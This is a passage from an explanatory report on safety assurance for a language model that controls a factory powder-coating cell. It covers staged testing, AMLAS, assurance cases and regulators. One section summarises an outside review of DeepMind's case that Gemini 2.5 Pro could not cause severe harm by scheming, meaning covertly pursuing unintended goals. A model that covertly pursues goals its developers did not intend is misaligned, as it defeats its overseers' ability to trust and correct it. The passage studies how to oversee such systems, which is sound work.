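A model may also be replaced before its tests are finished. Running 3,000 orders in shadow mode and another 3,000 with approved actions would take about seven months, longer than GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT. A plant that repeated both stages in full for every version might never let the model act independently. It would be quicker to give the old and new versions the same orders and concentrate the tests on those where their plans differ.

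### What researchers and companies have tried

Several groups have published methods a plant operator could borrow from, but the trials they report involved cars, software and research papers, not a general-purpose model in a working factory.

The most detailed method is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides it into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detection component for a car's emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

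AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and focuses on models trained offline from labelled examples. A plant that rents a language model can't carry out the stages on data and training, because the developer controls both. It can make more use of the early stages, in which engineers decide which safety requirements the model has to meet and make each one measurable. For the cell, "the coating must hold" could become "the time and temperature must fall within the powder supplier's limits". Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional backup can reduce what the engineers need to prove about the model.

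Machine builders have shown some interest in assurance cases. Engineers from the machine-tool maker TRUMPF co-wrote *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). The team's software lets data scientists attach test results to the claims in an assurance case, so that an outside assessor can check and repeat the work. However, they demonstrated it on wrongly labelled pictures of traffic signs, not on a production task.

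Kube and colleagues provide a checklist of readiness criteria. The highest-rated robot model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12% of them, and only 3.4% of the models met any criterion on safety and compliance. About 81% of the papers contained something relevant to reacting to danger in real time, but only one model got credit for doing it. The true figures may be somewhat higher. On three papers that an expert also graded, the language model that did the scoring missed 22.6% of the criteria the expert considered fulfilled. A paper may also leave out features that a product has. The criteria are probably most useful to a plant as questions for a supplier, such as how the robot signals that it is unsure.

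NIST's *Super Intelligence (SI) for Manufacturing* describes a research programme on AI, which US agencies were ordered in September 2026 to call "super intelligence". NIST plans to study shadow mode, and to detect drift by comparing a system with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real equipment. A twin that took its temperature from the oven's faulty sensor would presumably drift too. NIST will also work on verifying agents whose answers vary, which it says existing practice does not address. Its test bench will start with the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulated chemical plant, and move to physical equipment later. NIST expects to deliver the benchmark software in the 2028 fiscal year, so the programme is not yet evidence that these methods work. In GovCIO Media & Research's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, NIST's Jesse Dunietz says the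 standards community has barely worked out how to assure older predictive systems.

The rules for medicine factories may also change. According to meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), drug companies have asked to use language models in critical work under a risk-based framework. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing their exclusion from this work. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the exclusion would matter little, because language models would still struggle to meet the other requirements. For example, a company can't easily prove that test data is independent of training data it has never seen.

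Vendors already advertise staged autonomy. Sight Machine (2026), an industrial software company, used a trade fair to preview planned agents that would start by making recommendations. Manufacturers could then let the agents control specific settings as they prove reliable. This resembles the last two steps for the cell, but the announcement includes no results, no threshold for reliability and no event that would end the agents' control.

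The X-ray mirror experiment, which succeeded with fixed controls and human approvals in place, is still the closest thing to a trial of these steps on real equipment. But a laboratory chamber making one product is a much weaker test of the envelope claim than a factory that takes new orders every day.

### Cases written to reach a conclusion

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually know the answer they want. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that AI developers may set out to show that a system is safe instead of asking whether it is. A plant would have the same problem. If an engineer has spent a year installing the model, and the company has promised its customers faster delivery, the doubt about the order form may simply be marked "risk accepted" in the document.

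*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter way of writing these cases, acknowledges that this bias comes naturally when people argue for something. It considers competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually arrive near the end. It therefore also asks authors to search for defeaters throughout, record the search, and consider a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion.

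Barrett and colleagues, for example, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and listing some of the argument's weaknesses, but found large gaps. For instance, DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also had not estimated the risks from the remaining doubts or explained why those risks were acceptable.

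DeepMind argued in part that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers responded with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any deception. In the powder-coating cell, too, one bad recipe that an engineer approves could cause harm even if the model isn't deceptive.

The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked certain skills on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. A plant's offline tests have the same limitation, which is one reason to follow them with shadow mode and approved actions.

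Independent review also has problems. DeepMind had little involvement in this review, so the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information they would normally request. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counteracts the author's bias but could lead to an unfair verdict. Four person-months of work is a lot for a small manufacturer to fund for one round of comments on one cell, although that case covered a far more general system.

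Searching for defeaters can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that some organisations search only once, and that the search can become superficial without a systematic process. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. In two case studies, these records exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning, but they can't ensure that anyone acts on them.

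For the cell, the plant could ask an engineer from another site to write the counter-case before reading the main one. That engineer might point out that all 3,000 test orders came from regular customers, or that the order form has no space for cleaning methods. The main case's authors would then have to produce evidence, narrow the top claim or estimate the remaining risk. The engineer should also have the authority to delay the next step. The plant could check how thorough the review is by leaving a known gap in a draft, such as a missing thermostat test.
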